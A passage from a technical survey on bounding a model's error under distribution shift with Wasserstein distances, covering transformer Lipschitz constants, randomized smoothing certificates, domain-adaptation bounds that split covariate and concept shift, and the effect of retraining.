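where V and A are matrices of the layer's parameters and ‖·‖ is the most that a matrix can stretch a vector. With ‖V‖ = ‖A‖ = 1 and B = 3, this is 313 for 100 tokens and 3,123 for 10,000 tokens. They also give a bound that doesn't depend on n, but it grows exponentially with B² and is about 1.8 billion in the same example.

Castin and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the constant grows with √n for all but extremely long sequences, and they built inputs for the language model BERT on which this growth occurs. On passages from *Alice in Wonderland*, the constant near each input grew more slowly, roughly as the fourth root of n, so doubling the length raised it by about 19% instead of the 41% that √n growth would give. For pretrained GPT-2, the constant could grow faster than √n, which they suspect is because the size of a sequence's token vectors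 is linked to its length.

Transformers normalize token vectors before or after each attention layer, which keeps B below a limit set by the parameters. But this doesn't bound the rate of change of the whole network. Brau and colleagues point out that layer normalization divides by the spread of a token's coordinates, so its own rate of change grows without limit as the spread approaches zero.

Text inputs are not vectors, so the bound needs a distance defined on texts. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) uses the Levenshtein distance, the minimum number of characters one must insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other. Two different texts are at least one edit apart, so any loss with values between 0 and 1 is 1-Lipschitz in this distance, even the 0–1 loss. However, the resulting bound is never better than the total variation bound, because any mass moved to a different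 text travels a distance of at least 1, which makes W_1 at least as large as total variation.

Another response is to redesign transformers to have a small Lipschitz constant. Kim and colleagues proposed an attention layer that uses distances between vectors instead of dot products, and proved that it is Lipschitz, though their bound on the constant grows with sequence length. Furuya, Murari and Schönlieb (2026), in *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers*, constructed transformers that are Lipschitz for every setting of their parameters, and showed that these can approximate functions within a Lipschitz-constrained class to any desired accuracy. Their theorem shows that suitable parameters exist, but whether training can find them is an empirical question.

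Newhouse and colleagues measured how much such a constraint worsens next-token prediction on internet text. In their 145-million-parameter models, they removed layer normalization, changed the scaling of attention and capped the weights after every training step.

| Model | Bound on the Lipschitz constant | Next-token accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained baseline | none | 39.4% |
| Tight cap on the weights | 10 | 21.2% |
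| Looser cap | 10^110 | 36.5% |
| Loosest cap | 10^264 | 39.5% |

A Lipschitz constant of 10^264 makes the error bound useless for any measurable shift. The true constant may be far smaller, because the method multiplies the worst cases of all the layers, which probably never occur together. Over a batch of 393,000 tokens, the largest internal value in that model was 160, compared with 148,480 in the baseline. On the much easier task of predicting Shakespeare's text, a small transformer with a constant below 2 reached 60% accuracy.

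Constraining the Lipschitz constant appears to reduce accuracy less for images. *LipNeXt* (2026) scaled Lipschitz-constrained image classifiers to billions of parameters and improved on earlier ones in both ordinary accuracy and certified accuracy, the share of images whose correct classification provably survives any small change to the image. As of October 2026, Brau and colleagues knew of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks, the older design for images.

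### Using the slope where the data lie

A global Lipschitz constant is set by the steepest point of the loss, even if no data lie near it. If the loss g(z) at the pair z = (x, y) is β-smooth, meaning that its gradient ∇g changes by at most β per unit of distance, its average slope on μ can replace the global constant.

1. A smooth function stays close to its tangent: g(z′) differs from g(z) + ∇g(z)·(z′ − z) by at most (β/2)‖z′ − z‖².
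2. Average this over any coupling of μ and ν. The difference in error is at most the average of ‖∇g(z)‖ · ‖z′ − z‖ plus β/2 times the average of ‖z′ − z‖².
3. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of the product is at most the product of the two root mean squares. Choose the coupling that is cheapest for p = 2. The root mean square of ‖z′ − z‖ is then W_2.

With G for the root mean square of ‖∇g‖ under μ, the result is

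|E_μ(θ) − E_ν(θ)| ≤ G · W_2(μ, ν) + (β/2) · W_2(μ, ν)².

Lee and Raginsky prove a related bound without β, but it requires knowing the average size of the gradient under every distribution within a given distance of μ, not only under μ.

With squared error and every label 0, the predictor f_θ(x) = 0.5x has loss g(x) = 0.25x². The slope of g is 0.5x, which has no upper limit, so the global Lipschitz bound is infinite. If the inputs shift from N(0, 1) to N(1, 1), then G = 0.5, β = 0.5 and W_2 = 1, so the new bound is 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75. The error actually rises by 0.25, from 0.25 to 0.5. All of the gap comes from the first term, which allows for a shift that moves every point in the direction that increases its loss. In this example, the rises and falls in the loss cancel much as they did for absolute error.

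Doubling every input is such a shift. The new distribution is N(0, 4), and W_2 is still 1 because the root mean square of the moves is 1. The error rises by exactly 0.75, to 1.0, so the bound is the best possible for this loss at this distance.

The bound takes a simpler form for a loss that is smooth everywhere and never negative. A step of length ‖∇g‖/β against the gradient lowers such a loss by at least ‖∇g‖²/(2β). The loss can't fall below 0, so ‖∇g‖² is at most 2βg. This gives G ≤ √(2β · E_μ(θ)), and the bound on the new error becomes

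√E_ν(θ) ≤ √E_μ(θ) + √(β/2) · W_2(μ, ν).

A predictor with no error on μ therefore has an error of at most (β/2) · W_2² on ν. With β = 0.5 and W_2 = 0.1, that is at most 0.0025. The Lipschitz lemma's bound is proportional to the distance itself, so it is much larger for small shifts.

Smoothness rules out functions with corners, such as absolute error, the hinge loss, and networks with the common ReLU activation, which outputs the larger of its input and 0. The original lemma covers all of these. β is also a worst case over the whole space, so for a deep network, assuming smoothness replaces an unknown global bound on slope with an unknown global bound on curvature.

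### The worst loss within a given distance

Instead of bounding the worst case, one can compute it. Let ε be a distance and ask for the highest expected loss on any distribution ν with W_p(μ, ν) ≤ ε. Lee and Raginsky use a duality formula by Gao and Kleywegt:

highest loss within ε = min over λ ≥ 0 of { λε^p + average over z from μ of max over z′ [ g(z′) − λ‖z − z′‖^p ] }.

The multiplier λ sets the penalty for transport. Each point z moves to the z′ with the greatest penalized loss, which is the loss at z′ minus the penalty for moving there. The term λε^p is the penalty for using the whole transport budget. The right side is at least the expected loss under any ν within ε, because under an optimal coupling the loss at z′ is the penalized loss plus the penalty. The average penalized loss is at most the second term, and the average penalty is at most the first. The harder half of the theorem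 is that some λ makes the two sides equal.

In the example with g(x) = 0.25x², N(0, 1) and ε = 1 (with p = 2), the best move under a penalty λ above 0.25 takes x to λx/(λ − 0.25). The expression to minimize, λ + 0.25λ/(λ − 0.25), reaches its minimum of 1.0 at λ = 0.5, where every x moves to 2x. This matches the worst case found before.

The formula doesn't need a Lipschitz constant, so it also applies to a loss that jumps. Lee and Raginsky consider data spread evenly over the interval from 0 to 1 and a predictor whose loss is 0 below 1 and some large number α from 1 to 2. With p = 1, the loss rises most within distance ε when the points nearest to 1 are moved up to 1. For small ε, the formula gives a worst loss of α√(2ε), which has the same square root as the bound with t. For α = 20 and ε = 0.005, the worst loss is 2. Ordinary training would choose this predictor over one whose loss is always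 1, because the data contain no point at 1 or above. Training that minimizes the worst loss within ε, a form of distributionally robust optimization, would choose the other.

Lee and Raginsky apply it to domain adaptation, in which one has labelled data from μ but only unlabelled data from ν. They assume that an unknown transformation of the inputs turns μ into ν and carries the labels along. They don't have to estimate the transformation, only the Wasserstein distance between the two sets of inputs, and unlabelled samples are enough for that. Let ε be at least this distance, let θ̂ have the lowest worst-case error within ε of μ, and let θ* have the lowest error on ν. Then

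E_ν(θ̂) ≤ worst error of θ̂ ≤ worst error of θ* ≤ E_ν(θ*) + 2Lε.

The first step holds because ν is within ε of μ, and the second because θ̂ has the lowest worst-case error. The third holds because every distribution within ε of μ is within 2ε of ν. So on a domain with unseen labels, the error of θ̂ is within 2Lε of the best predictor's error, apart from extra terms for finite samples. Unlike the bound of Redko and colleagues, this one doesn't need a term for a shared predictor.

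If every predictor's loss has Lipschitz constant L, applying the lemma twice shows that ordinary training, which picks the predictor with the lowest error on μ, also comes within 2Lε of the best error on ν. Robust training helps when some predictors have steeper losses, because the chain above uses L only for the loss of θ* and needs no Lipschitz constant for the deployed predictor.

### Adding noise to the input

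Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts*, leave the network alone and randomize its input. Before each prediction, they add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate of x, and then run the network once. The noisy versions of two nearby inputs x and x′ have overlapping distributions, whose total variation distance is erf(‖x − x′‖ / (2√2 σ)). The function erf rises from 0 towards 1, and here it is never more than 0.4‖x − x′‖/σ. By the total variation bound, the network's average 0–1 errors over the two noise distributions differ by at most this much. Since erf bends downwards for positive arguments, averaging over a coupling that keeps labels gives

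|E_μ − E_ν| ≤ erf(W_1 / (2√2 σ)) ≤ 0.4 · W_1/σ,

where both errors are those of the randomized classifier. The network can be anything, attention layers included. If W_1 is half of σ, the accuracy can change by at most 20 percentage points.

The noise removes the jump in the first example of this section, but it leaves the classifier right only about half the time on both domains. With σ = 1, the points at −0.001 and 0.001 give errors of just under and just over 50%. If a point were three standard deviations from the boundary instead, the noise would make the answer wrong only about 0.1% of the time. The method therefore works best for a network that stays accurate when noise is added, and Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues train theirs on noisy images.

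Their distance need not be measured between pixels. A change of lighting can move an image far in pixel space, although three numbers, the factors for red, green and blue, describe the change completely. They measure the shift in such numbers and add the noise to them too. For a shift in hue, which rotates the colours of an image around the colour wheel, they rotate each image's colours by a random angle drawn uniformly from the full circle. An image and its shifted copy then have exactly the same distribution after randomization, so no hue shift can change the accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the certified accuracy was 87.9%. For shifts in the strengths of red, green and blue, they kept one randomly chosen colour channel, rescaled it, and certified an accuracy of 87.1%. Computing certificates from 100,000 samples at 99.9% confidence took about 25 seconds.

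These two guarantees are so strong because the randomization destroys exactly the information that the shift alters. The method requires knowing the kind of shift in advance, and applying two shifts in a row must be equivalent to applying one shift whose parameters are the sum of theirs. Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues name weather, user preferences and facial expressions as harder cases, where fixed distance functions may not be suitable. They also set the distance between two image-label pairs with different labels to infinity, so the certificate covers only shifts in which every image keeps its label.

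## Is it enough to compare the inputs, or must the labels be compared too?

Suppose half of a domain μ is the input 0 with label −1, and the other half is the input 10 with label +1. A second domain ν has the same inputs in the same proportions, but with opposite labels. A classifier that is always right on μ is always wrong on ν, so its 0–1 error rises from 0 to 1. The Wasserstein distance between the two input distributions is 0. The distance between the joint distributions of inputs and labels is 2, because the optimal transport plan leaves every input in place and changes its label.

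The joint distance depends on how far apart the classes are. If the inputs were 0 and 1, it would be 1, because moving each mass to the other input, which now has its old label, covers less distance than changing its label. The bound on the rise in error would hardly change, because a predictor that is right on both inputs would have to be steeper. With half the absolute error as the loss, which equals the 0–1 error when predictions are −1 or +1, the lemma of Wang and colleagues bounds the rise by 1.02 for the inputs 0 and 10, and by 1.12 for 0 and 1. The actual rise is 1 in both cases.

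A joint bound can also cover the 0–1 error. In *Class-based Subset Selection for Transfer Learning under Extreme Label Shift*, Goyal and Edwards (2025) use a classifier that picks its answer at random, choosing each class with the probability the model assigns to it. The expected 0–1 error then varies smoothly with those probabilities and changes by at most max(R, 1) · W_1(μ, ν) between domains.

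Joint bounds require labels from both the source μ and the target ν, but in domain adaptation only the source has them. Input-only bounds fit this situation better, but they still need an assumption about the target's labels. In the example, the flipped target and an unflipped one have identical inputs, so any bound computed only from source data and target inputs is the same for both. The classifier's error is 1 on the flipped target and 0 on the unflipped one, so a bound that holds for both must be at least 1.

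### The error of the best shared predictor

Shen, Qu and colleagues (2018), in *Wasserstein Distance Guided Representation Learning for Domain Adaptation*, put the missing information into an extra term. They consider labels and predictions between 0 and 1, absolute error, and a class of R-Lipschitz predictors. Write μ_X and ν_X for the two input distributions. Then for every predictor in the class,

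E_ν(θ) ≤ E_μ(θ) + 2R · W_1(μ_X, ν_X) + λ,

where λ is the smallest value of E_μ(θ′) + E_ν(θ′) that any single predictor θ′ in the class can reach. (This λ has nothing to do with the transport penalty of the previous section.) The proof compares θ with the best shared predictor θ*.

1. On ν, the error of θ is at most the error of θ* plus the average disagreement |f_θ(x) − f_θ*(x)|, by the triangle inequality.
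2. The disagreement depends only on the input, and it changes by at most 2R per unit of distance because each predictor changes by at most R. Its average on ν is therefore at most its average on μ plus 2R · W_1(μ_X, ν_X).
3. On μ, the average disagreement is at most E_μ(θ) + E_μ(θ*), again by the triangle inequality. Adding up gives the theorem.

Shen and colleagues replace the kernel condition of Redko and colleagues with the Lipschitz condition. They also assume that both domains share one labelling rule, but their proof doesn't use this assumption. If the rules differ, λ accounts for the difference. When every label flips between 0 and 1, the two errors of any prediction add up to 1, so λ = 1 and the theorem gives no useful bound.

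A shared rule doesn't guarantee a small λ either. Suppose all of μ is at −0.001 with label 0 and all of ν is at 0.001 with label 1. One rule that jumps at 0 gives both labels, but a predictor with R = 1 can change by at most 0.002 between the two points, so λ is at least 0.998. We can drop λ if the shared rule is itself Lipschitz, with constant R₀. The loss |f_θ(x) − rule(x)| is then Lipschitz with constant R + R₀, so the error changes by at most (R + R₀) · W_1(μ_X, ν_X).

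Nobody can check λ without target labels, since it includes an error on the target. Anyone who had those labels could measure E_ν(θ) directly and wouldn't need the bound. In practice, people assume λ is small because they believe one model could do well on both domains. That belief is plausible for photographs of the same objects from two cameras, but false when the domains have no classes in common. Goyal and Edwards point out that λ is at least 1 in that case.

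### Aligning the features

A neural network turns each input into a vector of features, which its last layers classify. The theorem suggests training the network so that these features have nearly the same distribution in both domains, which makes W_1 between them small. To estimate W_1, Shen and colleagues train a second network, the critic, to maximize the difference between its average outputs on source and target features, with a penalty that keeps it close to 1-Lipschitz. By Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality, this difference approximates W_1. They then adjust the feature network to reduce both the difference and the classification loss on the source labels.

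Their method averaged 82.4% accuracy on the target category across twelve pairs of product categories from Amazon reviews, against 77.8% for training on the source alone. Across twelve pairs of image collections, it averaged 92.7% against 85.4%. It beat the next best alignment method by less than one percentage point in both tests, and they reported each method's best result from a search over settings, so I would not read much into the ranking.

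Alignment reduces one term of the bound, but nothing in the training objective keeps λ small, and λ depends on the features the network learns. The feature network could place the target's positive reviews where the source's negative ones are, and vice versa. The features would then match perfectly and every prediction on the target would be wrong, as in the flipped domain at the start of this section.

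When the two domains have different proportions of each class, perfect alignment always does harm. Suppose that half of the source reviews are positive and 90% of the target reviews are. If the features have the same distribution in both domains, any classifier on top of them gives the same share p of positive answers in both. Its error is at least |p − 0.5| on the source and |0.9 − p| on the target, so the two errors add up to at least 0.4. For labels 0 and 1 and absolute error, the same argument gives, for any features,

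E_μ(θ) + E_ν(θ) ≥ |share of positives in μ − share of positives in ν| − R · W_1(μ_X, ν_X),

where μ_X and ν_X are now distributions of features. The average prediction can differ between the domains by at most R · W_1, and each domain's error is at least the gap between its average prediction and its share of positives. When the shares differ, bringing the features closer together raises this lower limit on the total error.

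*On Label Shift in Domain Adaptation via Wasserstein Distance* (Le, Do and colleagues, 2021) cites earlier work in which forced alignment worsened predictions on a target with very different label proportions. Goyal and Edwards call this negative transfer and credit Zhao and colleagues (2019) with confirming it in theory and in experiments.

### Predictions in place of missing labels

Another approach keeps the joint distance and uses the model's predictions as the target's labels. Courty and colleagues introduced one such method, joint distribution optimal transport, in 2017. Its cost for pairing two points is a weighted distance between the inputs plus a distance between the labels. Let ν_θ be the target distribution with each true label replaced by f_θ(x). Training minimizes W_1(μ, ν_θ) over θ, which pushes the prediction for each target input towards the labels of nearby source inputs.

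This can work well when nearby inputs have the same label, but we can't use W_1(μ, ν_θ) to tell when they don't. In the flipped example, a classifier that is right on μ predicts the old labels on ν, so ν_θ equals μ and the distance is 0.

The general reason is that the missing piece is the target error itself. By the triangle inequality, W_1(μ, ν) ≤ W_1(μ, ν_θ) + W_1(ν_θ, ν). One way to turn ν_θ into ν is to leave every input where it is and change its predicted label to the true one. Under absolute error, this costs E_ν(θ) on average. Putting both facts into the lemma gives

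E_ν(θ) ≤ E_μ(θ) + √(R² + 1) · (W_1(μ, ν_θ) + E_ν(θ)).

The unknown error appears on the right side of the inequality with a factor of at least 1, so the inequality holds whatever that error is and doesn't constrain it. A useful guarantee needs an assumption to avoid this circularity. In a table comparing earlier bounds, Chen and Xia list the bound behind joint distribution optimal transport as still containing λ, plus one further term.

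A few real labels from each domain help. Andéol, Kawakami and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Domain Invariant Representations by Joint Wasserstein Distance Minimization*, prove a joint bound on features with the same constant, L√(R² + 1), and an added term for sampling error. They then suppose that a share s of a domain's data has true labels and that a classifier labels the rest. The distance between this mixture and the real domain is at most

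(1 − s) · D · √(K/2),

where D is the diameter of the space of features and labels, and K is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence of the classifier's label probabilities from the true ones. When the input determines the label, K is the cross-entropy loss. The randomly chosen labelled points can estimate K, so ordinary classifier training on both domains also reduces this part of the distance.

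The factor 1 − s helps little by itself. Their main experiment used 3,000 labels from each of two collections of digit images, which is 5% of MNIST and 4% of the more varied SVHN, so almost all of the reduction has to come from a low K.

### How much should a changed label count?

A joint distance adds a distance between inputs to a distance between labels, and the units of the two have no natural relation. Let a be the weight on inputs, so that moving a pair costs a‖x − x′‖ + |y − y′|, and let C_a be the least average cost over all couplings. Step 4 of the lemma's proof bounds the change in loss by R‖x − x′‖ + |y − y′| when L = 1. This is at most max(R/a, 1) times the cost with weight a, so

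|E_μ(θ) − E_ν(θ)| ≤ max(R/a, 1) · C_a(μ, ν).

The weight a = R gives C_R itself, and no other weight can give a smaller bound, so the best relative weight of inputs and labels is the slope of the predictor.

Two examples show what happens with other weights. Both use the predictor f_θ(x) = 0.2x − 1 and absolute error, so R = 0.2. In the crossing example, μ is again half (0, −1) and half (10, +1), while ν is half (7, −1) and half (3, +1), so the two classes have moved past each other. The error rises from 0 to 1.4. In the relabelling example, all of μ is at (0, −1) and all of ν is at (0, +1), and the error rises from 0 to 2.

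| Weight a on inputs | Bound, crossing | Bound, relabelling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 1.4 | 20 |
| 0.2 (equal to R) | 1.4 | 2 |
| 1 | 5 | 2 |
| 10 | 32 | 2 |

With a = R, the bound is exact in both examples. With larger weights, the optimal plan in the crossing example pairs the nearby points, 0 with 3 and 10 with 7, and changes both labels. With a smaller weight, a real label change contributes too little, and the factor R/a that corrects this also multiplies the contribution of label changes that were already weighted correctly.

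At a = 0 only the labels count, which is no better than counting only the inputs. Le and colleagues define label shift as the smallest average label mismatch over all maps that carry the target's inputs onto the source's, and prove that it equals the Wasserstein distance between the two marginal label distributions. If the classes are balanced, flipping every label leaves this distance at 0.

In neural networks, labels usually get too little weight in the transport cost. Andéol and colleagues observe that feature vectors are typically several orders of magnitude larger than label vectors, so an unweighted transport plan pairs points mostly by their features. They replaced the single critic on feature–label pairs with a critic that has one output per class, which amounts to transporting each class separately.

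| Critic used in training | MNIST accuracy | SVHN accuracy | Joint distance between domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.7% | 69.8% | 16.5 |
| Features only | 96.3% | 79.0% | 12.4 |
| Features and labels together | 96.5% | 78.6% | 11.0 |
| One output per class | 96.5% | 84.6% | 5.5 |

Adding the labels to the distance did not improve accuracy until they were given enough weight. The model trained without a critic also didn't use the unlabelled images, so some of its lower accuracy comes from having less data. On PACS, a set of photos, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object, the single joint critic did worse than every other option. The critic with one output per class averaged 80.2%, against 78.5% for features only, but it was seven points worse on the paintings.

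### Splitting the bound into covariate shift and concept shift

A joint distance is a single number, so it doesn't show whether the inputs or the labels changed. The obvious way to split it is to add the distance between the input distributions to the average difference between the two labelling rules at the same input. This sum can be smaller than the joint distance, although Goyal and Edwards state a lemma that it cannot. Suppose μ and ν share a labelling rule that gives label 0 at the input 0 and label 1 at the input 0.01. Let μ have 90% of its mass at 0 and the rest at 0.01, and let ν have the reverse. The distance between the input distributions is 0.008 and the labelling rules are identical, so the sum is 0.008. The joint distance is at least 0.8, because 80% of the mass must move from label 0 to label 1.

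Chen and Xia (2025), in *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts*, identify another flaw in comparing labelling rules at the same input. If the target contains inputs that never occur in the source, the source has no labelling rule there, so the comparison can take any value. They instead compare the labels of nearby inputs, using a transport plan to determine which inputs count as nearby.

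Their measure of covariate shift is an entropic transport cost,

S_cov = min over couplings γ of μ_X and ν_X of (average distance moved + η · H(γ)).

H(γ) is the relative entropy of the plan with respect to the coupling that pairs inputs independently. It is 0 when the plan is that coupling and grows as the starting point determines the destination more closely. Setting the weight η (β in the paper) to 0 gives W_1. For any η > 0 there is exactly one best plan, γ*.

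Uniqueness matters because the second measure depends on the plan. In the toy example, two plans tied for the lowest cost with p = 1. If the label records whether the input is odd, moving every mass one step changes every label, and moving only the mass at 0 to 3 changes a third of them. Concept shift is then the average, over pairs (x, x′) from γ*, of the distance between the label distribution at x in the source and the one at x′ in the target:

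S_cpt = average over (x, x′) from γ* of W_1( μ(y | x), ν(y | x′) ).

Let the loss change by at most L_pred per unit of change in the prediction and by at most L_lab per unit of change in the label. Their Theorem 3.10 is

E_ν(θ) ≤ E_μ(θ) + R · L_pred · S_cov + L_lab · S_cpt.

The proof follows that of the earlier lemma, using a particular coupling. We pair the inputs by γ*, and for each pair we couple the labels so that the average distance between them is as small as possible. This gives a valid coupling of μ and ν, so the steps up to the Lipschitz conditions apply. The average distance between paired inputs is at most S_cov because H is never negative, and the average distance between labels is S_cpt.

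The separate constants can tighten the bound considerably. For cross-entropy on two classes with probabilities kept between 0.01 and 0.99, L_pred is 100 and L_lab is 4.6, whereas a single constant would have to be 100. The theorem also covers random labels, regression and any number of classes.

Choosing the plan by input distance alone can loosen the bound. In the crossing example, γ* with a tiny η pairs 0 with 3 and 10 with 7. S_cov is then about 3 and S_cpt is 2, so the bound is about 0.2 × 3 + 2 = 2.6. The best joint plan gives the exact value, 1.4.

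Despite its name, the "concept shift" term S_cpt can also be positive when there is no concept shift. The toy example with its original labels is a pure covariate shift, yet S_cpt is 1 because the labels, like the inputs, change by 1 on average. With η > 0, even two identical domains generally have a positive S_cov, and a positive S_cpt if labels vary with the input, because the entropy term spreads the plan over neighbouring points.

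### Estimating the two shifts

Computing the transport cost between two samples overestimates S_cov badly when inputs have many dimensions. Chen and Xia correct for this by splitting each sample in half, into μ′ and μ″ for the source and ν′ and ν″ for the target. They estimate S_cov as the square root of the absolute value of

½W(μ′, ν′)² + ½W(μ″, ν″)² − ½W(μ′, μ″)² − ½W(ν′, ν″)².

The subtracted terms compare each domain with itself, so they contain only sampling error. In a simulation with 70-dimensional normal distributions, the corrected estimate stayed accurate at every true distance tested.

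The estimate of S_cpt is the average distance between paired labels under the best transport plan between the samples. With noisy labels this estimate is too high, because a single label stands in for the whole distribution of labels at each input. If two identical domains label every input by a fair coin flip between 0 and 1, the true S_cpt is 0 but the estimate is about 0.5. The excess is provably at most the sum, over the two domains, of the square root of the lowest squared error that any model could reach.

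The guarantee for the input estimator holds only when η = 0 and the one for the label estimator only when η > 0, so no single value of η gives both. The corrected input estimate can also fall below the true distance, so the final number is an estimate of a bound and can be lower than the real error.

In their 2025 paper, Chen and Xia tested the method on data from a competition to predict how mutations change the temperature at which an enzyme loses its structure. The data cover 9,000 mutations in 180 enzyme families. They trained a small network on the largest family, treated the other 179 as targets, and plotted the estimated bound against the measured error. The overall trend lay close to the line where the two are equal. In their conclusion, they describe the method as enabling "accurate pre-deployment error prediction", but the algorithm takes labelled target data as input. With such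 data one can measure the error directly, so the bound adds only the split into two terms.

### What the 2026 paper adds

Chen and Xia's 2026 paper keeps the same bound and gives its full proof. It also proves that the transport plan between samples approaches the true plan as the samples grow, though the argument works only for η > 0. The new tests are more informative than these proofs.

One experiment measures the effect of label noise. Source labels were normal with mean ‖x‖ and standard deviation σ, and target labels had a mean 1 higher, so the true S_cpt is reported as 1. The estimate was too high by 0.14 at σ = 0.5, by 0.49 at σ = 1 and by 1.45 at σ = 2. At σ = 2, where the noise is larger than the shift, more than half of the estimate is due to noise.

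For image classifiers, distances are measured between the features just before the last layer, and that layer is treated as the predictor. This avoids having to bound a deep network's Lipschitz constant. If the last layer outputs class probabilities and differences between outputs are summed in absolute value, the layer's Lipschitz bound R is half the largest distance between the weight vectors of two classes. The guarantee then concerns learned features, so the bound can change during training as the features change.

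The experiments compared ordinary training with two alignment methods on ColoredMNIST, a two-class digit task in which colour predicts the label in the training domains and mostly predicts the opposite label in the hardest test domain. The estimated bound tracked the test error throughout training, and the alignment methods had smaller bounds and lower errors than ordinary training. For an ordinarily trained model on the hardest test domain, S_cpt was between 1.45 and 1.49 for every η from 0.001 to 0.2. If different labels are 2 apart, over 70% of the paired mass joins points with different labels, so the features place images near others of the wrong class. On PACS, with 2,048 features instead of 128, the bound was much looser but still followed the error within each run.

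They also compare their bound with Zhao and colleagues' bound on synthetic data with 10 inputs, where the true labelling rules are known. Their own bound was tighter once the shifts were large. Both bounds did worse in the test with a growing covariate shift, because the model had learned nearly the right rule and its error hardly changed while the bounds grew.

Finally, they repeat the enzyme test with 60 source families and 120 target families, and again find the bound close to the measured error. They conclude that a large concept shift between families explains why the competition was so hard. That may well be right, but S_cpt would also be large if all families followed one rule under which the temperature changes quickly with the inputs, or if the measurements were noisy. Telling these explanations apart would require comparing the labels of mutations with nearly identical inputs in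 different families, and checking how much labels vary between equally close inputs within one family.

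## What if the model is retrained for the new distribution?

The bounds so far keep the parameters fixed while the data change. But people who notice a shift often retrain the model, which changes the parameters too. Let θ_μ be the model's parameters for the old domain and θ_ν its parameters for the new one. The quantity to bound is now E_ν(θ_ν) − E_μ(θ_μ).

### One change at a time

We can split this difference into a data step, in which only the domain changes, and a parameter step, in which only the parameters change. The steps can come in either order:

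- Data first: [E_ν(θ_μ) − E_μ(θ_μ)] + [E_ν(θ_ν) − E_ν(θ_μ)]
- Parameters first: [E_μ(θ_ν) − E_μ(θ_μ)] + [E_ν(θ_ν) − E_μ(θ_ν)]

Both sums are exact, because the middle terms cancel. If we change the data first, we need to know how steeply the old model's loss varies with the data, and how much the new parameters change the error on the new domain. If we change the parameters first, we need to know how steeply the new model's loss varies with the data, and how much the new parameters change the error on the old domain. Before retraining, we have only the old model, so we can bound the data step only by changing the data first.

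Let L_x be the Lipschitz constant of the loss in the input–label pair, for the model in the data step. Let L_θ be the Lipschitz constant of the expected loss in the parameters, for the domain in the parameter step. Then

|E_ν(θ_ν) − E_μ(θ_μ)| ≤ L_x · W_1(μ, ν) + L_θ · ‖θ_μ − θ_ν‖.

In the toy example, the inputs move from 0, 1, 2 to 1, 2, 3, the label equals the input, and the predictor is 0.9x. Suppose retraining changes the predictor to 0.95x. Its error on the new inputs is then 0.1, the same as the original predictor's error before the shift.

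| Order | Data step | Parameter step | Total | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data first | +0.10 | −0.10 | 0 | 1.90 + 0.10 = 2.00 |
| Parameters first | +0.05 | −0.05 | 0 | 1.95 + 0.05 = 2.00 |

Here L_θ is the average input, which is 2 on ν and 1 on μ. The parameter term has exactly the right size in both rows but the wrong sign, because retraining lowered the error and a bound built from distances has to allow for an increase.

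Schapiro and Zhao use one coupling to bound the effects of both the distribution shift and the parameter change, in a lemma that also contains a sharpness term. They multiply both distances by the largest of three Lipschitz constants, those for the label, the input and the parameters. In the toy example, these are 1, 0.95 and 3, where the parameter constant is 3 because the largest input is 3. Their proof adds input and label distances, which makes W_1 equal to 2, so the two distance terms sum to 3 × (2 + 0.05) = 6.15. Using a separate constant for each distance gives a smaller total.

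### Two optimal models need no parameter term

The two-term bound holds for any two parameter vectors, however we obtained them. If each model is the best available for its own domain, we can do better:

E_ν(θ_ν) ≤ E_ν(θ_μ) ≤ E_μ(θ_μ) + L_x · W_1(μ, ν).

The first step holds because no model has lower error on ν than θ_ν, and the second is the data step. Swapping the domains gives the same inequality in the other direction. So the two errors differ by at most L_x · W_1, where L_x is now the larger of the two models' constants. If training only gets within τ of the lowest error on each domain, we add τ to this bound.

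This result is older than its use in machine learning. Rachev and Römisch (2002), in *Quantitative Stability in Stochastic Programming*, prove it for problems of choosing the decision with the lowest expected cost. Training is such a problem, with parameters as the decision and loss as the cost. One of their examples is a newspaper seller who orders copies each morning without knowing the day's demand. Suppose a copy costs $1 and sells for $3, and unsold copies are worthless. For any given order, a change of one copy in demand changes the day's profit by at most $3. If demand rises by two copies every day, the best expected profit therefore changes by at most $6. It actually rises by $4, because the seller orders two more copies and makes $2 on each.

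The parameter term therefore matters only for models that are not optimal, for instance because training stopped early or used wrong labels. It is still useful to bound how far the parameters move, because this determines whether repeated retraining converges.

### How far do the best parameters move?

Suppose that E_μ is γ-strongly convex in the parameters, meaning that it lies above each of its tangents by at least γ/2 times the squared distance from the point of contact. Suppose also that the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters changes by at most β per unit of movement in the data.

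1. At a minimum the gradient is zero, so ∇E_μ(θ_μ) = 0 and ∇E_ν(θ_ν) = 0.
2. Strong convexity makes the gradient grow by at least γ per unit of distance from the minimum. So γ‖θ_ν − θ_μ‖ ≤ ‖∇E_μ(θ_ν)‖.
3. Since ∇E_ν(θ_ν) = 0, the vector ∇E_μ(θ_ν) is the difference between the average gradients at θ_ν under μ and under ν.
4. By the coupling argument, that difference is at most β · W_1(μ, ν).

The result is

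‖θ_μ − θ_ν‖ ≤ (β/γ) · W_1(μ, ν).

The bound is exact for estimating a mean when every data point shifts by the same vector. With the loss ½‖θ − z‖², the best θ is the mean of the data and β = γ = 1. The shift moves that mean by exactly W_1.

The ratio β/γ is large when the data barely constrain a parameter. Suppose the predictor is θx with loss ½(θx − y)², the inputs are 0.1 and −0.1 with equal probability, and every label is 0. The best θ is 0. In the new domain each label equals its input, so the labels move by only 0.1 but the best θ moves to 1. Here γ is the average of x², which is 0.01, and the gradient changes by 0.1 per unit of change in the label, so the ratio is 10 and the bound is again exact. Keeping θ = 0 in the new domain would give an error of only 0.005, compared with 0 after retraining, so a large change in the parameter can make almost no difference to the error.

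If the gradient jumps as the data change, β is infinite, but strong convexity still gives a weaker bound. On ν, θ_ν is at least as good as θ_μ. Its disadvantage on μ can therefore come only from two data steps, each worth at most L_x · W_1. Strong convexity makes that disadvantage at least (γ/2)‖θ_μ − θ_ν‖², so

‖θ_μ − θ_ν‖ ≤ 2√(L_x · W_1(μ, ν)/γ).

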